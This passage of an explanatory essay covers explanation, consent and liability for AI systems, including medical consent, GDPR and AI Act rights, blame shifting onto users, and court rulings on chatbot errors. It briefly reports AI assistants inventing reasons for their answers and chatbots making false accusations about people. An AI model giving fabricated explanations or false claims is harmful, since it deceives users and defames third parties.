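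Menon and colleagues consider informed consent a better guide to explaining individual outputs than whole models, because it grew out of a relationship between two people. They don't propose copying it exactly, and they say they haven't solved the problem of balancing norms against rules. Their lessons come from discussion and published guidance, and nobody has yet tested whether AI explanations designed this way lead to better decisions.

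### Unread forms and the limits of consent

Every member of Menon's team had signed a multi-page consent form at the dentist without reading it. Such forms can also become a way to protect the hospital legally. Since the 1990s, doctors have generally agreed that a form should contain enough information for a decision, use plain language and be short. Some now think no form can do all three at once.

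Language models can make the forms easier to read. Koliou and colleagues report that GPT-4 lowered the median reading level of forms from 15 academic medical centres from school grade 13.9 (university level) to 8.9. In a Korean study of liver surgery, however, reviewers rated the descriptions of risk lower after a model shortened the sentences. None of the studies of model-edited forms that Koliou and colleagues reviewed showed that patients understood more.

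The evidence for conversation is better. In a method called teach-back, the patient repeats the information in their own words and the doctor corrects any mistakes. In one systematic review, comprehension improved in all three trials of spoken discussions that used teach-back or a similar test, and in 11 of 13 trials of interactive digital tools. The effects on what patients remembered later were less consistent.

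The philosopher Onora O'Neill argued in a 2003 article that better forms could not remove some of the limits of consent. People consent to an action under a particular description. A patient may agree to "a blood test" without agreeing to "a test for HIV", even if the laboratory tests the blood only for HIV. A description can always include more detail, so no consent covers everything. O'Neill concluded that consent should mainly assure patients that nobody has deceived or coerced them. A doctor can provide this assurance with limited but accurate information, if the patient can ask for more and can withdraw consent.

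This is a good argument for short explanations that users can extend, although people who see no reason to doubt an answer may never ask for more. O'Neill's condition that the first explanation must not deceive is therefore particularly important for language models. An assistant that invents reasons for its answer fails that condition, however much detail it adds on request.

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014) that laws requiring disclosure usually fail, whether they concern medical consent, mortgages or privacy. For a disclosure to work, lawmakers have to choose the right information, companies have to present it well, and people have to read it, understand it and use it. Few disclosures meet all of these conditions. Lawmakers keep requiring them anyway, because disclosure looks cheap and hardly anyone opposes it.

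Ben-Shahar and Schneider also point out that disclosures accumulate, so even a short notice competes for attention with every other notice a person receives. Suppose someone asks an assistant 20 questions a day, and each reply includes 100 words about its sources and limits. At 250 words a minute, they would spend eight minutes a day reading these notices, or almost 49 hours a year. Most people would soon stop reading them, including any that mattered. Simpler wording helps only a little, because it doesn't make the choices themselves less complicated. Ben-Shahar and Schneider think people generally want advice more than data.

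Disclosure can have some effect even when few people read it, because journalists, competitors and regulators may read it. Menon and colleagues also suggest that developers may choose a design that is easier to explain if they know they will have to explain it. The criticism that few people read disclosures is most persuasive against notices that everyone gets before every transaction. It applies much less to an explanation that someone requests after a refusal, since that person has a specific question and a strong reason to read the answer.

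### Where a chatbot differs from a doctor

Patients can accept a short explanation partly because the doctor has a professional duty to act in their interests. In Moore v. Regents of the University of California (1990), a doctor had used a leukaemia patient's cells to develop a commercially valuable cell line without telling him. The Supreme Court of California held that doctors must disclose research or financial interests that might affect their medical judgement. A company that runs a chatbot must obey consumer law but doesn't normally have a duty to act in its users' interests. If it earns a commission when the assistant recommends a particular painkiller, the commission may be the most material fact about the recommendation. The legal scholar Jack Balkin has proposed that digital companies should owe their users duties like those of doctors and lawyers.

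A chatbot also usually doesn't check that the user has understood. A pharmacist may notice a puzzled look, or learn that the customer thinks "blood thinner" means aspirin. According to Koliou and colleagues, conversational tools can prompt patients to explain information back, but doing so does not establish that a patient is competent to decide or is choosing freely, so a clinician still has to judge both.

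Doctors must discuss reasonable alternatives, including no treatment where that is sensible, but an assistant may never mention that a pharmacist or an official leaflet would be a better source. Users also often have no alternative to the tool. Menon and colleagues expect that many people will have to use an AI system on the terms offered or not at all. An employee whose company has replaced its help desk with a chatbot may not even be able to refuse it. Knowing the chatbot's error rate would not give that employee a choice, but it would help them judge when to insist on speaking to a person.

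Koliou and colleagues describe a British experiment in which participants read about a patient who consented after a conversation with an AI system. Most participants (87.6%) thought the consent was valid, but only 59.5% were satisfied with it. When the researchers attributed the same conversation to a junior doctor or a surgeon, more than 93% were satisfied. The words were identical, so participants apparently cared who had said them, though the experiment can't show whether they were right to care.

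Surgery without consent violates a person's body, but a chatbot's answer changes nothing until the user acts on it, and the user can consult someone else first. A chatbot therefore doesn't need a signed consent form before it discusses headaches. But the user has no loyal professional to rely on, so the chatbot's operator has reason to disclose commercial interests, state the assistant's limits and direct people to better sources without being asked. Santangelo, De Angelis and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*, warn that even an accurate answer can undermine a patient's choice if it is unbalanced. They think hospitals that offer chatbots must tell patients that they are talking to a machine and how to reach a qualified professional.

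### Why a formula is not an explanation

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when an organisation uses solely automated means to make a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. For years, scholars disagreed about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation.

The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), on 27 February 2025, that the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of how automated decisions about them are made. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract that would have cost €10 a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found that she could not be relied on to pay. She asked how the assessment worked, and the dispute over the answer reached the Court.

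The Court held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to her personal data to reach the result. The explanation has to be concise and easy to understand. Neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither would let her understand and contest the decision. The Court suggested it might be enough to tell her to what extent different data would have changed the result.

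A small invented example shows the difference. Suppose a company accepts applicants who score at least 500, and calculates the score as

300 + 4 × months at current address + 60 × contracts paid on time − 90 × missed payments

An applicant with 20 months at her address, two contracts paid on time and one missed payment on record scores 300 + 80 + 120 − 90 = 410. Without the missed payment, she would have scored 500 and been accepted. If she has never missed a payment, that one sentence is enough for her to know what to dispute. She could work this out herself from a formula this short, but not from a model with billions of parameters.

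The ruling requires the company to describe what it actually applied, which is less than full interpretability but more than a plausible explanation. An explanation that named income when the postcode had caused the refusal would not comply. A company that used a language model for such decisions therefore could not safely pass on the model's own explanation without testing it.

The Court also held that a company with trade secrets to protect must submit the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the applicant may see. This lets an expert body examine details that would mean little to the applicant.

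Ankolekar points out that human oversight, which is meant to protect patients, can weaken their claim to an explanation under the GDPR. In most hospitals a doctor makes the final decision, so the decision may not count as solely automated. The Court reduced this problem for credit scores in December 2023, when it held in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21) that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. It is less clear whether the same reasoning applies to a doctor who nearly always follows a diagnostic system.

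Smith (2025), in *If transparency is the solution, are we really addressing the problems*, objects more broadly that an explanation of why one person was denied benefits may satisfy the law without revealing biased data or the influence of a private supplier. Many people also don't know that they have these rights.

### Who is owed what under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds duties, the strictest of which apply to systems it classifies as high-risk. It defines a "provider" as the organisation that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring, education and border control, and Annex I covers AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. In July 2026 the EU postponed many of the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities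 were not ready. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives the new dates.

| Rule | Who owes it | Who receives it | What they receive | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 13 | Provider of a high-risk system | Deployer | A system whose output they can interpret, with instructions for use | 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
| Article 50 | Provider of a chatbot or similar system | Anyone who interacts with it | Notice that it is AI, unless this is obvious | 2 August 2026 |
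| Article 50 | Provider of a system that generates content | Anyone who checks the content with suitable software | A machine-readable mark | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| Article 50 | Deployer | People exposed to deepfakes, emotion recognition and some AI-written news | Notice of the AI's role | 2 August 2026 |
| Article 86 | Deployer of most Annex III systems | Person significantly affected by a decision | An explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision | Unclear in practice before December 2027 |

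Article 13 concerns deployers, not the public. A bank that buys a credit-scoring system, for example, must be able to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must be clear, correct and complete, and cover matters such as the system's accuracy and known risks, but Article 13 doesn't require them to explain fully how the system works. The bank's staff also have to understand the instructions. The 2026 amendments require providers and deployers to support their staff's knowledge of AI, but not to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

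Article 86 is the closest the AI Act comes to a right to an explanation. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* page, a person can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" from a deployer that bases a decision on the output of an Annex III system. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on that person, who must also consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The decision doesn't have to be solely automated, so a bank can't avoid the duty by having an employee approve each refusal, which partly answers Ankolekar's paradox.

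However, Article 86 usually would not help the patient with the lung nodule. Diagnostic software is normally high-risk because it is a medical device, which puts it under Annex I, and Article 86 covers only Annex III. Annex III includes some health uses, such as emergency triage and decisions about eligibility for public healthcare. Other patients have to rely on the GDPR, national law and their doctor's ordinary duty to explain.

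It is unclear when Article 86 starts to apply. Most of the Act began to apply on 2 August 2026, and the amendments did not postpone this article. But it depends on whether a system is classified as high-risk, and the rules for classifying Annex III systems start on 2 December 2027. A person who requests an explanation before then may have to argue that the right already exists. The Act applies to older high-risk systems, meaning those on the market before the new rules start, only if their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. On that wording, a private lender that kept an old system unchanged might never owe an explanation under Article 86.

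The GDPR would still apply to many of that lender's decisions. Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. Partly for this reason, AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, expects Article 86 to have limited practical effect. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from BEUC, which represents European consumer organisations, argues that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. The Court's reasoning about the GDPR supports a similar reading, but the Court has not yet ruled on Article 86.

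Most of these rights belong to people about whom an organisation has made a decision, which usually excludes someone asking a chatbot a question. If a pharmacy's software automatically blocked the repeat prescription of the person on a blood thinner, they could seek an explanation under the GDPR, but they would have to show that the decision was solely automated and affected them significantly. When the same person asks a general assistant about ibuprofen, Article 50 of the AI Act entitles them to know that they are talking to an AI system. If the app is called an AI assistant, that may already be obvious, and the provider would not have to give them separate notice.

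## When explanation shifts responsibility to the user

An assistant can tell users that it is an AI system, give reasons for its answers and warn that it can make mistakes. This may help users make good decisions, but it may also help the company behind the assistant, because people may hold a user who received an explanation responsible for the outcome.

### Blame, liability, checking and choice

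Suppose the assistant wrongly tells the person on a blood thinner that ibuprofen is safe. It gives its reasons, and a line under the chat box warns that it can make mistakes. The person takes the drug and has a serious bleed. Four things may then have moved from the company to the person:

- Blame moves if other people, or the person themselves, think they should have known better.
- Legal liability moves if a court refuses to make the company pay, or reduces the damages, because of the warning.
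- The duty to check moves before anything goes wrong, when people start to expect users to verify answers that the company has not verified.
- The sense of having chosen moves if the person feels they knowingly accepted the risk, and so does not complain.

Different kinds of responsibility can shift to the user separately. A court might hold the company fully liable even though the user's family blames the user. Users can have a duty to check something they have no means of checking, and they can feel that they chose something when the only button on the screen was "I agree".

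### How an explanation might move blame

Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022), in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, describe how explanations could have this effect. They discuss algorithms that make important decisions about people, in hiring or healthcare for example, and explain them afterwards. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People blame others partly for the reasons on which they acted.
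2. An algorithm that gives reasons looks as if it acted on them, so people may blame the algorithm.
3. An explanation makes its recipient look as if they understand and control the outcome, so people may hold the recipient responsible too.
4. Designers decide what the algorithm explains, and they benefit if responsibility falls on someone else.
5. Therefore, explanations can draw responsibility away from designers.

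The first step comes from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. Lima and colleagues do not think algorithms deserve blame. A machine can't suffer punishment, so blaming it may let the people behind it escape blame. Language models may attract more blame than other systems because they sound more like people.

The third step concerns explanations such as "you would have received the loan if you had earned €5,000 more", which some researchers recommend because they give people more control over decisions. Lima and colleagues reply that this control is often an illusion. Telling applicants that they had too little collateral does not help them get more. Under American employment law, people who suspect discrimination have to prove it. An employer whose system explains its decisions may appear to have given these people the means to prove their case, even if they have no real insight into the system.

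The fourth step requires designers to have some freedom to choose between explanations. Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2023), in *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, show that designers have plenty of it. They took one refused applicant from an Australian credit dataset and used several methods to find what would have to change for the applicant to get credit. One method changed only the entry for the applicant's bank account, and another changed only the entry for other investments. A third changed all 14 entries, including the applicant's sex.

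A bank that wanted to hide discrimination could give the applicant the explanation about investments, which would be technically correct. Some explanation methods also involve chance, so the bank could rerun them until it got an explanation it liked. A carmaker could choose the explanation of a crash that points to human error. Goethals and colleagues describe these as possibilities and present no evidence of how often companies do such things.

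### Whom people blame

Three of the four researchers behind the 2022 argument later tested part of it. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023), in *Blaming Humans and Machines*, ran three studies with 1,153 people in total. In the first, people read about Taylor, a software developer whose job application an AI system had rejected. The rejection came with no explanation, with the explanation that Taylor lacked experience, or with the explanation that she was a woman. Participants rated how much blame the system, its developer and the hiring company deserved. In the other two studies, a hospital's AI system classified Taylor as non-urgent, and she either received medication or died.

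An ordinary explanation did not change how much participants blamed the system, the developer, or the company or hospital. The lack of any increase in blame for the system counts against the second step of the argument. Participants who stressed the machine's own role in the decision blamed the developer slightly more.

The discriminatory explanations did increase the blame that people placed on the developer and, to a lesser extent, on the company or hospital, but not on the machine. When Taylor died, the blame placed on the hospital increased most. An explanation that reveals a bad reason can therefore direct blame towards the people who built or used the system.

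The studies are limited because participants read one-sentence explanations in a written story and never dealt with a system that explained itself to them. The third step, that explanations make their recipients look responsible, matters most to users, but it remains untested because the researchers did not ask how much blame Taylor deserved.

### Jurors and doctors who use AI

The evidence is better for professionals who have to decide what to do with an AI system's result. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study in which Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 people to act as jurors in two invented malpractice cases. In one, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a patient's brain. The researchers randomly varied what they told the jurors about AI.

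| What jurors heard | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | Over 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleeding | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, with a figure for how often its all-clear results are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleeding | Nearly 75% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version, but jurors judged the radiologist more harshly when an AI system had found the bleeding. Bernstein calls this an "AI penalty" and suspects that people often assume AI gets everything right.

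That assumption can be badly wrong. Suppose 200 of 10,000 scans show bleeding, and an AI system flags 90% of these and 5% of the rest. It will flag 180 scans correctly and 490 incorrectly, so a radiologist who overruled a flag would be right 73% of the time. Jurors who hear only about the one flag that was correct cannot know this.

Telling jurors the AI's error rate made them more lenient, so in this experiment extra disclosure protected the radiologist who had used the system. It may not have helped the patient, who gets no compensation if jurors excuse the radiologist because the AI is fallible and nothing can be recovered from the developer.

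How a doctor uses AI also affects how people judge them. Penn State's *How AI-integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports a follow-up study in which nearly 75% of mock jurors thought a radiologist who read a scan once with AI had failed in their duty of care. When the radiologist read it twice, 53% thought so. Doctors can therefore protect themselves by checking more, though the extra reading takes some of the time AI might have saved.

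Doctors take a risk when they disagree with an AI, even if they have good grounds. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) asked American adults, German adults and German doctors about a cancer patient who came to harm after chemotherapy. Her doctor had given either a standard or a non-standard dose, and had either followed or rejected an AI recommendation. On a scale from 1 to 7, Americans rated the reasonableness of the non-standard dose 5.16 when the AI had recommended it and 4.74 when the AI had advised against it. German doctors also judged that dose more favourably when the AI had recommended it, but the difference was negligible among German adults.

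The AI systems in these studies gave findings and recommendations, not explanations, and the people on trial were doctors with a professional duty to their patients. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about chatbot users, but they suggest that a person who overrules an AI and is wrong may look worse than if they had never consulted it, which gives people a reason to accept advice they doubt.

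### Moral crumple zones

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, but here the person protects the technology. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots lost control. Elish argued that accounts of the crash concentrated on the pilots' errors and paid too little attention to how automation had left them poorly prepared to take over.

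Lima and colleagues similarly argue that people and organisations that use decision algorithms are closest to the harmful decision, so they may take on responsibility that belongs to the designers.

Explanations can shift more responsibility to the user by creating a record that the user had the relevant information. In the apartment experiments, seeing a model's formula made people worse at correcting an inflated price. If one of them had bought an overpriced apartment, the company behind the model could truthfully have said that the formula was on the screen.

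### Why consent can't repair a poor tool

In *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine*, Spector-Bagdady and London (2025), the latter being the philosopher who argued that careful testing should come before explanation, argue that a hospital cannot make up for a tool's shortcomings by telling patients about them. They accept that consent can make an otherwise wrongful act permissible, as it does with surgery, by letting patients choose according to their own values. But how a hospital sterilises its operating rooms is not a matter of personal values, so patients' signatures would not make dirty instruments acceptable.

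Some medical uses of AI are easier for patients to refuse than others. Patients might reasonably want to refuse a chatbot that screens them for depression before a therapy appointment, so it makes sense for the clinic to ask them. But if a hospital builds a warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, into its electronic records, neither patients nor doctors can usually opt out. In both cases, the provider needs good evidence that the tool is safe, effective and fair before it considers which uses require consent.

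Even in clinical trials, a patient's consent to an unproven treatment is not enough, because an ethics committee first has to judge that the risks are acceptable. The argument is harder to apply to a general assistant that someone consults at home, because no hospital selected it and the person may knowingly accept a rough answer. Still, a company with good reason to believe its assistant often gives dangerous answers about blood thinners can't make this acceptable by adding a warning that the assistant can make mistakes. Users can't discover how serious the problem is, and the company could fix it or block such questions.

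### What courts have made of warnings

In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia court ruled in May 2025 that a warning can help protect a developer. ChatGPT had summarized a lawsuit for a journalist and included false accusations against Mark Walters, a radio host. According to the ABA Journal, the journalist had seen disclaimers that some of ChatGPT's information might be incorrect. ChatGPT had at first replied that it could not open the link to the lawsuit. The journalist found within about an hour and a half that the claims were untrue, and never published them. The court held that no reasonable reader in his position would have taken the output as fact.

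Walters also argued that OpenAI was negligent in releasing ChatGPT knowing that it would invent things. The court replied that his argument would make a developer liable for every mistake "no matter the care it took" (quoted in Goldman, 2025, *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*). The concern is reasonable, since no developer can yet offer a general assistant that never makes mistakes. But the warnings that helped defeat Walters's claim appeared on the journalist's screen, so a warning to a user can weaken the position of an affected person who never saw it.

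In *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, Tedone (2026) notes that the court gave a lot of weight to this journalist's familiarity with ChatGPT. She questions whether courts will keep treating disclaimers this way as people come to trust AI more.

A Munich court took a different view in a case about Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results. The overviews had falsely linked two publishing companies to scams. The court issued a preliminary injunction on 28 May 2026 prohibiting Google from repeating the claims, according to PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation*. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) reports that Google argued users could check the linked sources and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court replied that being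 able to disprove a statement through further research does not normally excuse whoever made it, and that the overviews would be much less useful if people generally regarded them as unreliable.

The Munich court, whose ruling is not final, also found that none of the linked pages connected the publishers with the scams. A user who followed the links would have found no support for the claim, but might not have found anything that contradicted it. The Decoder cites an analysis by the company Oumi, which found that Google's linked sources did not support 56% of the overviews' correct answers. Users will find it hard to spot wrong answers by checking sources that often don't support the correct ones.

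In *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026), the activist Robby Starbuck alleges that Google's AI tools falsely accused him of crimes including sexual assault. Google asked the Delaware court to dismiss the case, partly because its tools carry disclaimers. The judge refused on 24 July 2026 because she would not decide the warnings' effect without evidence of what they had said, how prominent they had been, and which users had seen them. She distinguished *Walters*, which the Georgia court had decided after both sides had gathered evidence.

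Starbuck also bases allegations against Google on its AI's explanations of its own behaviour. He alleges that the AI's output described a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike, and stated that it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. The judge let both claims stand because at this stage they only had to be possible. Models' explanations of themselves are unreliable, so these would be poor proof at a trial unless company records supported them.

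Companies have had less success disclaiming responsibility for what their chatbots say. Schneier and Sanders (2026) describe in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* how Air Canada refused a discount that its chatbot had promised. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument in 2024 and saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the airline's website against another.

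A higher court in Hamm, Germany, reached a similar result in a case about two doctors who perform beauty treatments. Their website's chatbot had wrongly described them as specialists in aesthetic medicine, according to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026). The court held them responsible for the claim regardless of what data the chatbot had used, though it allowed an appeal. California passed a law in 2025 that prevents companies from arguing in civil cases that an AI system caused the harm autonomously.

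The California law still allows a company to argue that other people share the fault. If a court set the damages at $100,000 and found the injured person 30% at fault, the company would pay $70,000. Ignoring a clear warning might increase that person's share of the fault and reduce what the company pays, so companies have a reason to record which warnings they showed.

Schneier and Sanders want companies to answer for their chatbots as they would for human employees, even if that makes some services unprofitable. Their argument is persuasive for an airline's chatbot, because the airline can test the answers against its own prices. It is less persuasive for a general assistant, which answers questions about almost anything. If its developer had to pay for every mistake about medicine, the assistant might refuse to discuss ibuprofen at all, and users would lose warnings about the drug that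 are usually right.

### The case for explaining anyway

A company that gives no explanations also avoids responsibility, because people can't challenge reasons they haven't been given. In the studies about Taylor, the discriminatory explanations gave participants grounds for blaming the company's developer more. Participants would not have had those grounds if the company had rejected her without giving a reason.

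Some laws use explanations to keep responsibility with the organisation. *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Chung, Chung and colleagues, 2024) cites the American Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974. Lenders who refuse credit must give the specific main reasons, and may not simply say that the applicant's score was too low. This duty requires nothing of the applicant, but it means that a lender that can't identify the reasons for a model's decision can't lawfully use the model to refuse people.

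The same paper describes a European proposal, the AI Liability Directive, that could have had the opposite effect. Courts would in some circumstances have presumed that a fault involving a high-risk AI system had caused the claimant's harm. The presumption would not have applied if the defendant showed that the claimant had reasonable access to enough evidence and expertise to prove the link. Chung and colleagues concluded that a company could move the burden of proof back to claimants by publishing detailed documentation. The European Commission announced in 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, but a future law could have the same flaw.

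Lima and colleagues recommend models that are interpretable from the start, records of who made which decisions during development and use, and tests of how recipients understand explanations. They also want binding regulation, because a company could otherwise offer explanations to avoid stricter rules. If the law sets out in advance what the developer and deployer must do, an explanation can inform users without reducing those duties.

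### When a transfer is fair

It can still be fair for some responsibility to pass to the user. Adults are entitled to take risks, and only they know some of the facts that matter. Provided that the company has tested the product reasonably well, a transfer seems fair if three conditions hold:

1. The recipient understood the particular risk, rather than merely having had a chance to read about it.
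2. They could do something about it, such as check the answer or avoid the danger.
3. They had a reasonable alternative to accepting the risk.

An explanation can shift responsibility to the user only for the risk it describes. A user who accepts that an assistant may misjudge a drug interaction hasn't accepted that the company may leak their medical history.

The *Walters* and Munich rulings fit these conditions fairly well, although both courts were applying other rules. In *Walters*, the journalist knew that ChatGPT invented things, and he could check the claim and leave it out of his work. In the Munich case, people read a confident summary above their search results with no sign that it was doubtful, and the linked pages didn't show where the accusation came from. But Walters met none of the conditions. The journalist may fairly have taken on the duty to check before publishing, but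 that is a poor reason for Walters to bear the loss.

A notice that an assistant "may make mistakes" meets the first condition only weakly. Most users understand it, but it appears under every answer, so they can't use it to tell which ones to doubt. Suppose someone asks 20 questions a day, 5% of the answers are wrong, and each answer takes five minutes to check. Checking them all would take 100 minutes a day and find one mistake on average. The notice can fairly make users responsible for checking the few answers that matter most, if they have another source, but not for a fault that the company knows about and they don't.

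The company can often check an answer in far less time than its users would spend in total. If a million users each spent five minutes checking the same wrong answer, they would spend over 83,000 hours. A team that found and fixed the fault in 1,000 hours would save nearly all of that time. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the cost of accidents should fall on whoever can avoid them most cheaply. That will usually be the developer or deployer when many users encounter the same mistake, but it may be the user when avoiding the mistake depends on facts about their own health, provided the assistant asks for those facts.

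Suppose a developer publishes a forty-page report on a new model and discloses on page 31 that the model often misses drug interactions when people use brand names. The report would take over an hour to read, and few users will open it. But a hospital that wants to build the model into its own service has staff who can understand page 31, can test the model on the brand names its patients use, and can buy something else. Responsibility for the weakness can fairly pass to the hospital, but the hospital can't fairly pass it on to its patients. The report is also proof that the developer knew about the problem, which could make the developer's position worse if it did nothing to warn ordinary users.

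How much responsibility shifts to the person with the headache depends largely on what the assistant told them. If it said that ibuprofen was safe and the only warning was the general notice, hardly any responsibility should shift. They had no reason to doubt this answer in particular, and the reasons it gave would have reassured them. If it said that ibuprofen could cause serious bleeding with their medicine and told them to ask a pharmacist first, they understood the risk and knew how to avoid it. If they could easily have reached a pharmacist but took the tablets without asking, the choice was largely theirs.

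Some cases fall in between. If the assistant asked what other medicines the person was taking and the person left out the blood thinner, they share responsibility for an answer that would have been right for someone not taking it. If the assistant never asked, the company is mainly responsible, because someone who doesn't know that two drugs interact has no reason to mention one when asking about the other.

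## Disclosure in tiers

A specific warning about bleeding helps the person with the headache more than a general notice that the assistant can make mistakes. But a company can't write a specific warning for everything its model might say, and people would stop reading the warnings if it tried. Several researchers, most of them in medical ethics, have therefore proposed rules for how much to tell people in different situations.

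The proposals draw on two designs, tiers and layers. In a tiered design, the amount of disclosure depends on the use. For example, a hospital might mention its spelling checker on a website but ask permission before an AI system helps to plan an operation. In a layered design, which is a form of progressive disclosure, each use comes with several levels of detail, from a one-line notice to a technical report, and the recipient chooses how much to read.

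A tiered scheme fails if somebody puts a dangerous tool in a low tier, while a layered one fails if a person never opens the layer containing the fact that would have changed their mind.

### Consent, notification or neither

*Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* (Mello, Char and Xu, 2025) proposes a tiered disclosure scheme for healthcare organisations. It notes that doctors seldom tell patients about software that reads heart traces or calculates risks, although the software affects treatment. Yet many patients seem to regard AI differently. In recent surveys, 60% of American adults said they would be uncomfortable with a doctor relying on AI, and 63% said it was very true that they would want to be notified. Information about the use of AI is material if it would change a reasonable patient's decision.

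The scheme depends on two factors. One is the risk of physical harm from the tool, after allowing for the mistakes that staff will catch. The other is how much patients can do with the information, either by refusing the tool or by behaving differently. If both are high, the organisation asks for consent. If only one is high, it notifies patients, and if both are low, it does neither.

According to *Consent All the Way Down*, a critical commentary published by Stanford Law School, Mello and colleagues would notify patients about emails drafted by AI, because a patient who knows may question something that seems odd. They would do the same for AI-written summaries of nursing notes. A woman who knows that AI summarised the notes on her mother might check the summary and alert the nurse to a mistake.

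They don't recommend telling patients about every tool, because this could overwhelm them and erode their trust. But they want organisations to be open about their use of AI in general, even when nobody mentions it at the bedside, according to the Greenwall Foundation's *Navigating AI in Health Care*. They also limit the scheme to tools that a human oversees, since autonomous AI is rare in health care (Stanford Health Policy, 2025). An earlier scheme by Rose and Shapiro had the same three outcomes but also considered how independently a tool acts, Kusterbeck reports for Relias Media. This independence matters more for language models that act on a user's behalf.

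### Disclosure, assent and consent

Stein, Udaiyar and colleagues published a different scheme in *Patient expectations for artificial intelligence transparency and agency* (November 2026). They interviewed 20 members of patient and family advisory councils, which advise hospitals on care, from nine hospital sites in one American network. Each interview lasted about 20 minutes. The interviewees and one other member also rated survey statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

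The members agreed that all patients should be told how AI is used in their care (4.48 on average) but were close to neutral on whether patients should be able to opt out (3.33). They strongly rejected giving AI sole responsibility for treatment decisions (1.38). The gap between the first two scores suggests that people can want to know about a tool without wanting to refuse it, which is a good reason to treat information and choice separately. The scheme does this:

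| Tier | What patients are told | What patients do | Current parallel | Kind of AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | General written notice, for example on a website | Nothing | Routine diagnosis and treatment | Low risk, highly reliable, well-protected data |
| Assent | That staff will use the system if the patient agrees | Agree or decline | A physical examination | Moderate reliability, some risk that staff defer to it, or sensitive data |
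| Informed consent | Risks, benefits and alternatives | Consent or refuse after a discussion | Surgery | Lower reliability, little effective human control, or highly sensitive data |

For systems of intermediate risk, the tier also depends on what happens if the patient refuses. An AI scribe, for example, records a consultation and writes the doctor's notes. A patient who declines it loses nothing, because the doctor can write the notes instead, so assent is enough. But if trials had shown that a therapy chatbot made treatment for depression more effective, a patient who declined it might recover more slowly. Stein and colleagues would require a full discussion in that case, so that the patient understands the risk of refusing.

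They judge systems more by reliability than by whether anyone can explain them. Most doctors can't explain exactly how a CT scanner works, but they rely on its images. A very reliable AI system might therefore need only assent, even when the clinical stakes are high. This argument resembles London's about aspirin and has the same weakness, since someone must already have measured the reliability for the patients in question.

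Stein and colleagues also think doctors need not tell patients when they overrule an AI system, because patients expect them to use their own judgement. The interviews support leaving ordinary judgement to doctors, but this claim goes beyond that. If software flagged a possible tumour and the doctor dismissed the warning, many patients would probably want to know.

The researchers acknowledge that their sample was narrow. Of the 21 people surveyed, 20 were White and 17 had at least a bachelor's degree, and all had volunteered to advise a hospital. The researchers also devised the tiers themselves, drawing on remarks such as one member's view that a single disclosure per setting was fine. The study is evidence that some engaged patients would find such a scheme reasonable, but not that patients would understand the notices or make better choices.

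Other patients are more divided. In *Patient Attitudes Towards Ambient Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Consultations*, a survey of 54 people about AI that listens to appointments, 28 wanted notice, 13 did not mind and 13 preferred not to be told. *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* (Koshmanova, Kirkove and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split in Belgium, where some men wanted more information to take part in decisions and others preferred to rely on their doctor. No single amount of detail would suit both groups, which is the main argument for layers.

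### Layers of detail

Ursin, Lindner and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of explicability for medical artificial intelligence*, set out four questions that a patient might want a doctor to answer:

1. Was an AI system used?
2. How do AI systems generally work?
3. How does this particular system work, and for whom does it work badly?
4. Why did it give this result?

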